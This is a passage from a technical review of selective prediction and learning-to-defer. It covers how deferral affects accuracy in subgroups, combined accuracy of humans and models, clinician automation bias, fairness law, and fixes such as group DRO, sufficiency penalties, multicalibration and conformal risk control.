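A search picks out a subgroup partly because noise made it look bad, so the same data cannot give an unbiased estimate of how bad it is. The analyst can instead search one part of the data and fix the subgroup's definition, the two coverages and the expected direction before testing once on the other part to see whether the drop appears again. The definition should use only features available before the outcome, or the selection effect from the three-class example will reappear in the new data.

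Holdout data reduce false alarms but do not eliminate them. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors so that no real patterns remained, their decoy method selected at least one property in 23% of LongBench runs before the holdout check and 8.5% after it. A standard correction for multiple tests, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, lowered these rates to 4.6% and 1.4%. Repantis and colleagues note that repeatedly splitting the same results shows how sensitive a finding is to the split, but does not independently confirm it.

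The decoy method's main drawback is low statistical power. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 questions, it confirmed a true 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time. The true difference had to be 36 to 47 points for the method to confirm it in about 80% of simulations. A small audit can therefore miss a sizeable failure.

Deferral has the same trade-off. In the earlier example, the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 76.7%, and with 400 cases that drop was more than three times its standard error. If the analyst uses half of those cases to search for the subgroup, the same drop is only about 2.4 times its standard error in the other half, and a planned test at the 5% level would detect it about two-thirds of the time.

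Data-IQ partly avoids this problem because it finds its groups in the training data, leaving the whole test set for confirmation. Group membership is also fairly stable. Seedat and colleagues found that across different network designs, 91% to 95% of cases stayed in the same group in three datasets, and 77% did in the fetal data. But they didn't measure the stability of the accuracy curve, and a stable group's curve can still change from one test set to the next.

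## Does higher accuracy on the retained cases mean better decisions for a subgroup?

Retained accuracy does not cover the people whose cases the system defers. If a person decides those cases, the quality of decisions for a subgroup also depends on how many of its cases the system defers and how often the person is right about them.

### The accuracy of the model and the person together

Let c be coverage, A(c) retained accuracy and H(c) the person's accuracy on the deferred cases. Then:

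- combined accuracy: T(c) = c × A(c) + (1 − c) × H(c)

Let a(c) be the model's accuracy on the cases right at the threshold, as before, and h(c) the person's accuracy on the same cases. If deferring more cases doesn't affect how the person decides the other deferred cases, a small increase in deferral changes combined accuracy at the rate h(c) − a(c). So deferring more raises combined accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases at the threshold.

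Retained accuracy, by contrast, rises with deferral whenever the model's accuracy at the threshold, a(c), is below its accuracy on the cases it keeps, A(c). Suppose the model is right on 95% of the cases it keeps and 85% of those at the threshold, while the person would be right on 80% of the latter. Deferring the threshold cases raises retained accuracy but lowers combined accuracy.

In the earlier example, deferral raised retained accuracy for group A and lowered it for group B. In the table, people decide the deferred cases and are right on 80% of them in each group.

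| | Cases deferred | Model's accuracy on deferred cases | Accuracy with no deferral | Retained accuracy | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 of 900 | 70% | 88.7% | 98% | 92% |
| Group B | 50 of 100 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Everyone | 350 of 1,000 | 73% | 87.8% | 95.8% | 90.3% |

Retained accuracy happens to change in the same direction as combined accuracy for both groups, but it would not if the people deciding the deferred cases were better or worse at the task. If they were right on only 60% of group A's deferred cases, that group's combined accuracy would fall to 85.3%, even though its retained accuracy would still be 98%. If they were right on 48 of group B's 50 deferred cases, that group's combined accuracy would rise to 83% despite the drop in retained accuracy.

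The effect of deferral on a group can also be written without retained accuracy. If M_g is the model's accuracy on group g's deferred cases and H_g is the person's accuracy on them, then:

- change in group g's accuracy = (1 − c_g) × (H_g − M_g)

For group B, this is 0.5 × (80% − 90%), or −5 percentage points.

### Deferring to a weaker decision-maker

Researchers can easily measure combined accuracy when the second decision-maker is another model, because both models can answer every question. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a small model on 1,218 questions about research articles. The small model was right on 92.7%, and the larger Gemma 4 31B-it was right on 87.5%.

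Deferring the small model's least confident 10% of answers to Gemma raised combined accuracy to 93.4%, but deferring 50% lowered it to 87.7%. These figures imply that Gemma answered about eight more questions correctly than the small model did among the first 122 deferred, but about 69 fewer among the next 487. With a more accurate version of the small model, deferring even 10% lowered combined accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%.

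*System Switch* (2026) found that deferral did not improve accuracy at any rate for doomGemma, a fast model trained to make decisions in a game. The model was right on 86% of test questions, and the slower reasoning model that took over its least confident decisions was right on 69%. Deferring by confidence still beat deferring at random, so a confidence score can rank cases well even in a system that would do better without deferral.

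### Finding the cases where a person does better

The best rule for maximising combined accuracy compares the two decision-makers case by case. As Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, set it out, the system should defer case x only if:

- P(person is right | x) > highest class probability given x

A threshold on the model's uncertainty doesn't account for how accurate people would be on the same cases. Cases that are hard for the model may be equally hard for a person, and a person may find it easy to judge cases on which the model is confidently wrong. In the example with groups A and B, people who are 80% accurate on all cases would help group B most by taking the 50 cases on which the model is confident but only 70% accurate, and leaving the uncertain ones to the model.

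One way to estimate human error is to measure how often experts disagree. In *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, Popat and Ive (2023) trained models to detect depression from hospital discharge summaries, each labelled by several teams of experts. The teams disagreed on about 10% of the summaries. Popat and Ive found that combining the model's uncertainty with predicted human disagreement could improve the choice of cases to refer. But disagreement is an imperfect measure of human error, since experts can agree and all be wrong.

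Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the part of the system that decides who answers must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases each decision-maker handles better. This becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and may be impossible if the person uses information the system cannot observe. For example, a doctor may know things about a long-standing patient that are not in the records. The system can learn how accurate doctors are on average for similar records, but not which patients a particular doctor knows well.

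Assigning each case to either the person or the machine can also waste information. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the two use different features, and accuracy is 50% however the cases are divided between them. A predictor that combines the machine's signal with the person's feature is more accurate.

### Unequal coverage

When the same threshold applies to everyone, a subgroup's retained accuracy can rise a lot because the system defers most of its cases. Suppose a model is right on 75 of a subgroup's 100 cases. The system keeps 20, of which 19 are correct, and defers 80, of which human reviewers get 52 right. Retained accuracy rises from 75% to 95%, but combined accuracy falls to 71%, because the model was right on 56 of the deferred cases. If the system keeps 90% of everyone else's cases, the quality of human review matters far more to this subgroup than to others.

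Coverage can differ widely between subgroups. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested deferral on chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). When the system aimed to defer the 10% of images with the lowest top class probability, it deferred 48% of those with a pneumothorax. Two methods that also account for human accuracy deferred 38% and 46% of them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold also abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, which tend to be the minorities that fairness methods are meant to protect.

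Even if the model and the person are each fair, their combined decisions may not be. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) shows this for *equality of opportunity*, which requires a decision-maker to find the same share of positive cases in every group. Suppose a model and a doctor each detect half of the ill patients in each of two groups. In one group they detect different patients, and in the other they detect the same ones. A good deferral rule could find every ill patient in the first group but only half of those in the second.

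Reviewing deferred cases also takes time, so *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating accuracy, differences between subgroups and clinicians' workload together. If clinicians can review only a fixed number of cases, deferring a case from one group leaves less time for cases from other groups.

### Students in different year groups

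Unequal coverage isn't always evidence of unfairness. *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Tracing Models* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) studied models that use a student's earlier answers on Eedi, an online mathematics platform, to predict whether the student will answer the next question correctly. When a model is uncertain, the platform could give the student more questions or ask a teacher to judge the student's understanding.

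Mitton and colleagues tested three models with Monte Carlo dropout and set each to abstain on 20% of predictions. Abstention rates were between 19% and 22% for female students, male students and those who had not specified a gender. The rates were also close to 20% at every level of student ability, but they rose with age, from 15–18% in Years 5–8 to 22–29% in Years 9–11.

Mitton and colleagues do not consider it unfair that the models abstain more often for older students. They argue that older students get harder questions, on which the models are more uncertain, so no year group has more abstentions than the difficulty of its questions warrants. They add that a platform wanting equal abstention rates would need a separate threshold for each group.

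Another of their results casts doubt on this explanation. Average uncertainty was *lower* where questions were harder (correlation −0.62), because the models could confidently predict that students would fail. That result may mostly reflect how difficulty changes within a five-question quiz, so the pattern between year groups could differ. Comparing abstention rates for older and younger students on equally difficult questions would test the explanation. Whether older students are worse off also depends on how well teachers or extra questions identify what they have misunderstood.

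### Clinicians who know that the model has deferred

The combined-accuracy formula requires the person's accuracy on deferred cases. Researchers often estimate this from decisions people made without AI, which assumes that people decide the same way when they know a model has declined to answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

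Each clinician read nine cases, drawn from 45 based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Clinicians had to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to one of two groups:

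- 125 clinicians saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions, including wrong ones.
- 134 clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of potentially harmful predictions, but still saw the others.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the hidden set, because a real system would hide some correct predictions by mistake. The table shows clinicians' decisions about the conditions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

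| What clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model had deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions recovered some of the accuracy clinicians lost when they saw wrong ones. The remaining gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. But clinicians still missed significantly more of the treatments patients needed than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in these patients.

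Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions for which they could still see a prediction. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since the cases without AI always came first, but it would not easily explain why clinicians missed more treatments but did not give more unnecessary ones.

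Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians who had used the tools were also more likely to be older, male and physicians, so experience with the tools may not be the cause. Training might reduce the problem, but the experiment did not test that. It was also an online survey, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients.

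The experiment favored deferral in one respect, because about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. An uncertainty score usually hides many more correct predictions, so clinicians would also lose useful advice.

### Human accuracy depends on the mix of cases

Pesenti and colleagues found that the mix of deferred cases can also change how people decide. They asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies, all passed on by a deferral system, as smooth or not smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pictures, depending on the participant's assigned group.

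Participants were right on 79% of smooth galaxies when they were rare, 72% when they were half of the pictures and 62% when they were common. Average accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with either uneven mix. Participants also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority.

This is the opposite of the usual finding in visual search, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and started to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. Their evidence for this is exploratory, and participants received no feedback that might have corrected their expectations.

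If the mix matters, changing the threshold can alter a person's accuracy on cases the system was already deferring. Comparing h(c) with a(c) leaves out this effect. A hospital would have to measure combined accuracy at each threshold it is considering, instead of applying one figure for human accuracy to the whole curve.

### Discrimination or protection?

*Unequal Uncertainty* examines deferral under UK law, using consumer credit and predictions of reoffending as examples. It argues that abstention divides people into those who get a decision informed by the model, because its prediction was confident, and those whose case goes to a loan officer or judge who has not seen the prediction. If the model is more uncertain about under-represented groups, their members will more often face longer waits and inconsistent human decisions.

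According to the paper, an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to amount to *direct discrimination*, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership. *Indirect discrimination* is more plausible. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

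Reducing errors would be a legitimate aim, but an organisation would need evidence that sending uncertain cases to unaided people does reduce errors, and that no less discriminatory option would work. An early version of the paper said that abstention is not a lawful solution, but the later version makes its lawfulness depend on this evidence.

Public bodies have a further duty to investigate. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias, and the court did not require proof that the software was biased.

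The paper argues instead for *selective friction*, in which the decision-maker still sees an uncertain prediction but with a warning. This puts everyone through the same process and preserves the information in the prediction. However, a warning might prompt a biased lender to reject someone the model rated as a good risk. The paper cites research in which most human overrides of algorithms were no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups.

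In the clinician experiment, clinicians did worse when they saw wrong predictions than when the system hid them, which is a reason for caution about friction. But the system showed those predictions without a warning, so the experiment did not test friction and doesn't show which of the two designs is better.

If a model serves a group badly, deferring more decisions about that group may also protect it, and a person may know things about an applicant that sparse data do not show. Lenders and colleagues designed a system that rejects both uncertain predictions and those it identifies as possibly unfair, and explains each rejection so that a person can review it. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent yes-or-no prediction for a subgroup, so that a group does not lose coverage merely because it is small.

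The model's predictions alone are not enough to decide between these arguments. In one comparison in *FairlyUncertain*, methods that did not abstain scored best on five of six fairness measures, but the comparison left out the decisions a person would make on the deferred cases.

The formula for a group's change in accuracy implies that a high deferral rate magnifies the effect of human review, whether good or bad. If people are right on 80% of a group's deferred cases and the model on 60%, deferring half of the group's cases raises its accuracy by 10 points. If people are right on only 50%, the same deferral lowers the group's accuracy by 5 points. Mitton and colleagues measured deferral rates by group but not the accuracy of human review, while Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' accuracy but did not compare groups of patients. *Unequal Uncertainty* calls for a related test of whether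 people override uncertain predictions more often for some demographic groups than for others.

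## Which changes to the model or its score restore improvement in every subgroup?

A repair has to change either the model's predictions or the order in which the system defers a subgroup's cases. Retraining can change both, and a new uncertainty score can change the order. A separate threshold for each subgroup changes neither. Researchers have plotted subgroup curves for some of these repairs, but offer only proofs or results at a single deferral rate for others. They mostly judge the curves by eye, without testing whether a change between two coverage levels exceeds noise.

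### Training on the worst subgroup's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a small subgroup has little influence on the model. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) instead minimises the loss on whichever subgroup has the highest average loss.

Jones and colleagues retrained their models this way on all five datasets. With no deferral, the differences in accuracy between subgroups became much smaller. As the models deferred more cases, accuracy in the weakest subgroup rose consistently and about as fast as the group-agnostic reference, although small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

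Group DRO does not account for deferral, but it made the weakest subgroup's margins much more like those of the other subgroups. One likely reason is that the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer, is highest for confident errors. The loss is 3.9 when that probability is 2%, compared with 0.9 when it is 40%. To reduce a subgroup's loss, training therefore has to reduce its confident errors, which deferral cannot remove.

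The method needs subgroup labels for the training cases but not for new ones. It does not guarantee that accuracy improves steadily as more cases are deferred. In the earlier X-ray example, patients without a device fell into three blocks, with predicted chances of fluid of 2%, 40% and 60%. Suppose the model cannot tell patients within a block apart. If it minimises whichever is larger, the loss for patients with fluid or the loss for patients without, its predictions become about 14%, 84% and 92%.

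| Patients deferred, least confident first | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, patients with fluid | Accuracy, patients without fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 86% | 89% |
| The 100 with a predicted chance of 84% | 94% | 79% | 95% |
| Also the 800 with a predicted chance of 14% | 60% | 100% | 0% |

With no deferral, the model now detects 86% of patients with fluid instead of 52%, and overall accuracy falls by only two points. But deferral still lowers accuracy at some point in both subgroups, and eventually across all patients. Group DRO works better when the images contain signs that separate ill patients from healthy ones but that ordinary training has neglected.

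### Why sufficiency gives a steady curve

A second approach does come with a guarantee. Let X be the input, Y the outcome, D the subgroup and Φ(X) the model's *representation*, which is the set of numbers a network computes from the input before its final prediction. The representation satisfies *sufficiency* if:

- Y is independent of D, given Φ(X)

Cases with the same representation must then have the same distribution of outcomes in every subgroup. A representation can achieve this by leaving out features that relate to the outcome differently across subgroups, or by including the subgroup itself, because knowing the subgroup then adds no information.

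Shah and colleagues prove that sufficiency leads to monotonic selective risk, meaning that stricter deferral never increases the error in any subgroup. Their system predicts the mean, f = E[Y | Φ], and uses the variance, g = Var[Y | Φ], as its uncertainty score. The proof has three steps:

1. Under sufficiency, the mean and variance of Y given Φ are the same in subgroup d as in the whole population. The expected squared error for a case in subgroup d is therefore exactly g.
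2. The subgroup's mean squared error at threshold τ is the average of g over its kept cases, which is at most τ.
3. Raising the threshold to τ′ adds only cases with g above τ. Their expected error is higher than the average so far, so the subgroup's error rises.

Reversing the last step shows that stricter deferral lowers the subgroup's error. According to the published theorem, the error always falls, but it stays the same if the subgroup has no cases between the two thresholds.

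The proof uses only the mean and variance of Y, so their second theorem replaces sufficiency with a weaker condition:

- E[Y | Φ, D = d] = E[Y | Φ] for every subgroup d
- Var[Y | Φ, D = d] = Var[Y | Φ] for every subgroup d

The score based on x₁ alone worked for both groups in the toy regression because the average squared error at a given x₁ is the same in both.

A curve can be steady even when the weaker condition fails. It is enough for Doku's condition to hold within each subgroup, meaning that no confidence band has a lower average loss than the cases with higher confidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* calls this *rank-calibration*.

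For a two-class model, a sufficient representation produces a score that is calibrated in every subgroup if the final layer outputs the true probability given Φ. The earlier theorem then guarantees that accuracy never falls in any subgroup. But this guarantee does not cover subgroups defined partly by the correct answer, such as the patients with fluid in the original X-ray example.

### Training a model towards sufficiency

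In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, the researchers add a penalty to ordinary training:

1. For each subgroup, fit a separate small model that predicts the outcome from the shared representation.
2. For each training case, find the probability that its own subgroup's model gives to the correct label, and the probability given by the model of a randomly drawn subgroup.
3. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and sum over all cases.
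4. Adjust the representation to reduce this sum as well as the ordinary loss, then repeat.

If the model for a case's own subgroup gives the correct label a probability of 90% and the other model gives it 60%, the case adds log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, to the penalty. If the outcome depends on the representation in the same way in every subgroup, the models agree and the penalty is zero. Subgroup labels are needed only during training.

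The researchers compared this method with ordinary training and group DRO. Each table cell lists accuracy averaged over all coverages, followed by the average gap between two subgroups in precision (the share of positive predictions that are right).

| Dataset and subgroups | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Sufficiency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), by sex | 0.931, 0.220 | 0.911, 0.116 | 0.887, 0.021 |
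| CelebA, by gender | 0.852, 0.094 | 0.965, 0.018 | 0.975, 0.013 |
| CivilComments, by mention of Christianity | 0.888, 0.026 | 0.944, 0.013 | 0.943, 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device, by presence of a device | 0.929, 0.064 | 0.933, 0.080 | 0.934, 0.031 |

The sufficiency penalty gave the smallest precision gap on all four datasets. On Adult, it reduced the gap by about 90% but lowered average accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The researchers had made that test deliberately severe by removing all but 50 of the examples in which people of one sex had the positive label. On CelebA and CivilComments, average accuracy rose. A penalty that restricts the representation would not normally raise it so much, so the ordinary models may have been weak baselines.

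The plots for Adult are more direct evidence than a small gap, which does not prove that each subgroup's curve rises. With ordinary training, deferral improved overall accuracy but lowered precision in the weaker group. With the penalty, precision in the two groups quickly converged as coverage fell.

Shah and colleagues adapted the idea to regression in two ways. The first method trains one network to predict both the mean and the variance, assumes normally distributed outcomes, and uses the same kind of penalty. The second method, which doesn't assume normality, trains one network to predict the mean and another to predict the first network's squared errors. Each network has a penalty that compares squared errors instead of probabilities.

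They plotted error against coverage for each subgroup, which tests their criterion directly:

- On the insurance data, the two-network method without the penalty had errors that rose with deferral for both men and women. With the penalty, errors tended to fall for both.
- With the single network, men's errors rose without the penalty and stayed roughly flat with it. This removed the violation but produced no gain.
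- On data about crime in American communities, errors tended to fall with deferral in two subgroups even without the penalty. When the researchers split the communities into three subgroups by the size of their Black population, one subgroup's curve failed the criterion, and the penalty repaired it.

In the crime data, averaged over all coverages, the penalty reduced error by about 15% for communities that were at least 20% Black. But it raised overall error by 5% with the single network and 16% with the two-network method.

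The curves are based on little data. The insurance test set had about 200 people, of whom roughly 68 were men, so the men's curve at 20% coverage might depend on 14 people. Results also varied between training runs. Without the penalty, the single network's average error on the insurance data was 0.037, with a standard deviation of 0.026 over five runs.

### Calibration in overlapping subgroups

People belong to many subgroups at once, and a score that is calibrated for women and for older people may not be calibrated for older women. Multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated for every subgroup on a chosen list. Because the guarantee for two-class models applies to each subgroup separately, accuracy would never fall in any subgroup on the list.

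Exact calibration is unrealistic, but approximate calibration limits how much deferral can lower a subgroup's accuracy. Suppose a subgroup's accuracy is within δ of the stated confidence at every level. The model is then right at least t − δ of the time on cases with confidence above a threshold t, and at most t + δ of the time on cases below it. Deferring the cases below t therefore can't lower the subgroup's retained accuracy by more than 2δ. If δ is 3 percentage points, the drop is at most 6 points.

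*Multiaccuracy* is weaker, since it requires only that a model's average prediction be right in each subgroup. A subgroup's accuracy can still fall as predictions are deferred, even if the model is calibrated for the whole population. Suppose a model gives half of a small subgroup a 60% chance of an outcome and the other half a 90% chance, but the true rates are 90% and 60% respectively. The average prediction, 75%, is correct. Deferring the less confident half lowers the subgroup's accuracy from 75% to 60%.

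Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (2025), show that multiaccuracy can still be useful for abstention. Their classifier predicts "no" if the chance of a positive outcome is at most ε, predicts "yes" if it is at least 1 − ε, and abstains otherwise. If the underlying model is calibrated overall and multiaccurate for a suitable list of subgroups and rules, they prove that:

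- errors make up at most a share ε of all cases
- in every subgroup, the classifier abstains hardly more often than the best abstaining classifier for that subgroup from a chosen family

One classifier with one threshold can come close to the lowest necessary abstention rate in every subgroup, including overlapping ones. The comparison is with classifiers that combine a rule with no false positives and a rule with no false negatives, and answer only when the two agree.

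However, ε limits errors as a share of the whole population. If a subgroup makes up 2% of people and ε is 1%, the bound allows errors on half of the subgroup. The proofs cover how often the classifier abstains, not whether a subgroup's accuracy rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The experiments, which used synthetic data, did not test this either.

Multicalibration would give the stronger result, but it is harder to achieve. According to Casacuberta and Kanade, the number of training steps that known methods need grows as 1/ε² for multiaccuracy and 1/ε⁶ for multicalibration, where ε is the permitted error. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of steps by 4 for multiaccuracy and by 64 for multicalibration.

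### Separate thresholds do not change the order

If deferral harms a subgroup, giving that subgroup its own threshold changes how many of its cases are deferred, but not the order in which they are deferred. In the earlier example, group B had 50 confident cases with 70% accuracy and 50 uncertain cases with 90% accuracy. A threshold for group B can keep all 100 cases, for 80% accuracy, or only the confident ones, for 70%. Deferring none of them avoids the harm, but group B then gets no benefit from deferral. A score that reversed the order would give 90% accuracy on the 50 cases it kept.

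A separate threshold is more useful when a subgroup's accuracy rises and then falls as the system defers more predictions, because the system can stop deferring at the peak. It can also restore coverage to a subgroup whose predictions would mostly be deferred under a common threshold.

Recalibrating each subgroup separately has the same limitation if it preserves the order of the scores, as Rabanser and Papernot point out for whole populations. For group B, isotonic regression would give all 100 cases a confidence of 80%. Accuracy would then neither fall nor rise, because the scores would no longer distinguish the two blocks. An adjustment that reversed the order could help, but it would require knowing who belongs to group B and having enough data to be sure that the reversal is real.

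Separate thresholds are also unreliable for small subgroups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) tested a related method, which returns sets of possible answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. With a common threshold, the rate ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% across 12 groups defined by race and education. Separate thresholds raised the lowest group's rate to 92.5% but widened the overall range, because thresholds based on few people fit chance patterns too closely.

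Setting a separate threshold for each group can sharply reduce coverage, the share of questions the system answers. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), separate thresholds for each difficulty level of ARC Challenge questions reduced violations of the risk limit from 9–11% to zero, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a common threshold.

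### Changing the score without retraining

A different score can correct the order in which predictions are deferred without changing any prediction. On Waterbirds, for example, Sahoo and colleagues switched from the gap between a network's two largest raw outputs to the largest raw output alone. The table gives results with the general descriptions "waterbird" and "landbird".

| Network | Worst-group accuracy at 90%, 80% and 70% target coverage, using the gap | The same, using the largest output |
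|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 42.8%, 41.1%, 39.2% | 47.5%, 48.8%, 49.6% |
| CLIP trained on LAION data | 27.0%, 23.3%, 21.4% | 31.1%, 31.8%, 32.8% |
| SigLIP | 48.8%, 47.7%, 47.3% | 51.5%, 52.5%, 55.1% |

Changing the score turned the fall into a rise in all three networks. The rises are only 1.7 to 3.6 points, so any one of them could be noise, but a real effect is more likely because all three networks agree. The change also lowered average accuracy at 70% target coverage, by about one point for the two CLIP networks and five for SigLIP.

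This appears to be because the gap between the two largest outputs reflects the background more strongly. The largest output depends less on the gap, since it equals the average of the two plus half the gap. On Waterbirds, the gap predicted an image's subgroup much better than the average did.

On NICO++, accuracy in the worst context rose with deferral under both scores, but the gap worked better. With OpenAI's CLIP, lowering target coverage from 90% to 70% raised that accuracy from 82.0% to 93.4% using the gap, and from 80.0% to 85.9% using the largest output. So no replacement score is universal, and choosing one requires labelled cases from each subgroup.

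Coverage can also be more even between subgroups just because a score is less informative. Sahoo and colleagues checked for this by mixing random numbers into the gap score, which evens out coverage but makes deferral less accurate. On Waterbirds, using the largest output as the score gave a better combination of even coverage and low error than any of these noisy scores. On NICO++ with OpenAI's CLIP, a noisy score did at least as well on both measures.

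### Abstaining when the data rule out both answers

A method from June 2026 replaces the confidence score with a statistical test. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, the classifier works with yes-or-no outcomes and features that have a limited number of categories:

1. Put people with identical recorded features in the same cell. Let N be the number of people in the cell and T the number with the outcome.
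2. Starting from a uniform prior, describe the cell's true rate by a Beta(T + 1, N − T + 1) distribution.
3. Calculate how many positive outcomes a new sample of N people from the same cell might plausibly have. Predicting "yes" for everyone is acceptable if N positives are plausible, and predicting "no" is acceptable if zero are.
4. If both answers are acceptable, use evidence from larger subgroups that contain the cell. If neither is, abstain.

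The classifier makes a prediction when 3 of 6 people are positive, because both answers remain plausible, but abstains when 51 of 100 are positive, because it rejects both answers. The method checks every subgroup that the recorded features can define, so nobody has to list them in advance.

The classifier abstained for 50.4% of people in the Adult data, 9.6% in COMPAS (data on reoffending) and 11.3% in a bank's marketing data. On the remaining people, it was more accurate than a decision tree, a neural network and a multicalibration method in all 14 subgroups tested. In COMPAS, its accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 67.4% to 68.7% for the other three methods.

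This comparison favours the new classifier, because its training data included the outcome of every person in the test set, while the other models were trained on only 80% of the data. COMPAS has fewer than four people per cell on average, so a person's outcome can strongly influence the prediction for that person. The researchers argue that the method cannot overfit in the usual sense, but they leave testing it on new people to future work.

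The test also doesn't defer the least accurate predictions first. If 900 of the 1,000 people in a cell have the outcome, a new sample in which all 1,000 are positive is implausible, so the classifier abstains even though "yes" would be right 90% of the time. It still makes a prediction for the cell with 3 positives among 6. In the Adult data, the cells on which it abstains contain 362 people on average, compared with 17 in the others. The researchers varied the test's significance level to find the strictest workable setting but reported accuracy only at that setting, so their results don't show whether a stricter test would raise accuracy in every subgroup.

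## Can a threshold be chosen with a guarantee when the curve is not monotone?

An operator may want to promise that at most 5% of the predictions a system keeps are wrong. The operator has to choose the threshold using a limited set of labelled cases, the *calibration data*, so the measured error rate will differ somewhat from the true one. If a stricter threshold is always at least as safe, the operator can allow for this difference by choosing a threshold slightly stricter than the one that meets the 5% limit on the calibration data.

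When the curve is not monotone, tightening the threshold as a precaution can increase the error rate. With score A from the earlier comparison of two scores, 2.5% of the kept predictions are wrong at 60% coverage, but 10% are wrong at 10% coverage. An operator with a 5% error limit would meet it at 60% coverage but exceed it after tightening the threshold to reach 10% coverage.

### Conformal risk control

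Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced a widely used method that depends on this assumption. Let λ be the threshold, with larger values stricter, and let R(λ) be the average loss on n calibration cases. If B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit, the method chooses the smallest λ for which:

- (n × R(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, whatever the model. The cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The strictest threshold must also meet the limit. The proof has four steps:

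1. Pretend that the new case's outcome is known, and find the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
2. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most α.
3. The threshold the method actually chooses is at least as strict, because the formula assumes the worst possible loss for the new case.
4. A stricter threshold cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen threshold is also at most α.

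Step 4 fails if the loss is not monotone. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the expected loss can be made arbitrarily close to B. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that how high the expected loss gets in this example depends on the number of thresholds and calibration cases.

Suppose the limit is 10%, the strictest threshold produces no errors, and every other threshold has a true error rate of 20%, with errors independent between thresholds. With 100 calibration cases, each bad threshold has a 0.2% chance of passing by luck. The expected loss is 4% with 100 bad thresholds but 18% with 1,000, because at least one of the 1,000 nearly always passes. With 200 calibration cases, the expected loss for 1,000 bad thresholds falls below 1%. In a real sweep, neighbouring thresholds keep mostly the same cases, so a fine grid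 gives fewer independent chances of a lucky pass than this example assumes.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over possible calibration sets. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, that share averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so it was above 10% in many individual splits.

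### The error rate among kept predictions

Conformal risk control works directly for Chow's error rate, which never rises as the system defers more cases. The error rate among kept predictions is harder, since its denominator also changes with the threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, from August 2026, deals with this by rewriting the limit as a linear constraint. Let S = 1 if the system keeps an answer and W = 1 if the answer is wrong. Then, as long as the system keeps some answers:

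- P(W = 1 | S = 1) ≤ α exactly when the average of S × (W − α) is at most 0

The loss is 1 − α for a kept error, −α for a kept correct answer, and 0 for a deferred answer. With a 10% limit (α = 0.1), nine kept correct answers offset one kept error.

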